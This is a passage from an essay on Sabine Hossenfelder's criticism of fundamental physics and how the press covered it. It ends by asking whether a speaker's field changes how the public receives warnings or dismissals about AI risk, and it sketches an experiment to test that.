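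The Wall Street Journal took up the theme that September in *The Rise of 'Conspiracy Physics'*, an essay that described videos with outraged faces and spooky music and quoted Hossenfelder's joke that string theory is "not dead, it's undead". It attributed much of the videos' appeal to resentment of scientific authorities. Slashdot's *Wall Street Journal Decries 'The Rise of Conspiracy Physics'* quotes the essay's description of YouTubers who tell millions of viewers that groupthink has stopped physics from discovering anything important for fifty years. The essay also conceded that string theory has disappointed its founders and that the Large Hadron Collider has produced fewer breakthroughs than physicists hoped.

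*The New Crank Assault on Scientists* (2025), on the NeuroLogica blog, compares these YouTubers to the cranks who used to mail manifestos to random professors. The comparison fits some of them but not Hossenfelder, who spent two decades publishing in the field she attacks. Peter Woit, himself a critic of string theory, was more precise in *Epistemic Collapse at the WSJ*, where he wrote that the newspaper's summary would be reasonably accurate if "streamers" were replaced with "Sabine Hossenfelder". But he agrees with her that fundamental physics has suffered a kind of intellectual collapse, and he thought a serious discussion of this would have been worthwhile.

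No direct reply by Hossenfelder to Jarry or the Journal has turned up in a reliable text, but she gives her general answer in the videos Jarry quotes. She says that physicists invent particles to fit mathematics that is no longer connected to the world, and that they approve one another's grants for papers nobody understands well enough to criticise. She wants people to listen "because the future of physics depends on it", and she thinks the future of science and civilisation depends on physics. If she is right about even part of this, she has a duty to be blunt, and the popularity of her complaints is no argument against them. Her case is good for some of particle theory, as Woit's support suggests, but poor for science as a whole, where she has no more expertise than Jarry.

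Her commentary on physics is relevant to AI because it shows how she argues about a subject she knows. She starts with a specific, defensible complaint and extends it to fields she hasn't worked in. She does something similar with language models, going from real faults in current systems to a verdict on all future ones. But in Nautilus she agreed with Aschenbrenner that superhuman AI was coming soon and that governments underestimated it. That can't have pleased viewers who wanted to hear that Silicon Valley was talking nonsense, so telling a contrarian audience what it wants to hear doesn't explain everything she says.

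### Whether the speaker's field changes minds

All this assumes that viewers care whether a warning or a dismissal comes from a physicist. No experiment testing this for AI risk has turned up. Hoes and Gilardi varied what people read about AI, but not who was speaking. The Harvard study compared one audience's opinions before and after one event, so it can't separate the effect of the speakers' professions from that of their arguments. A proper test would show the same two-minute warning to several randomly chosen groups, introducing the speaker as a physicist to one, an AI researcher to another and the head of an AI company to a third. It would also need a version that dismisses the danger, because viewers may trust a physicist who reassures them but not one who alarms them, or the reverse.
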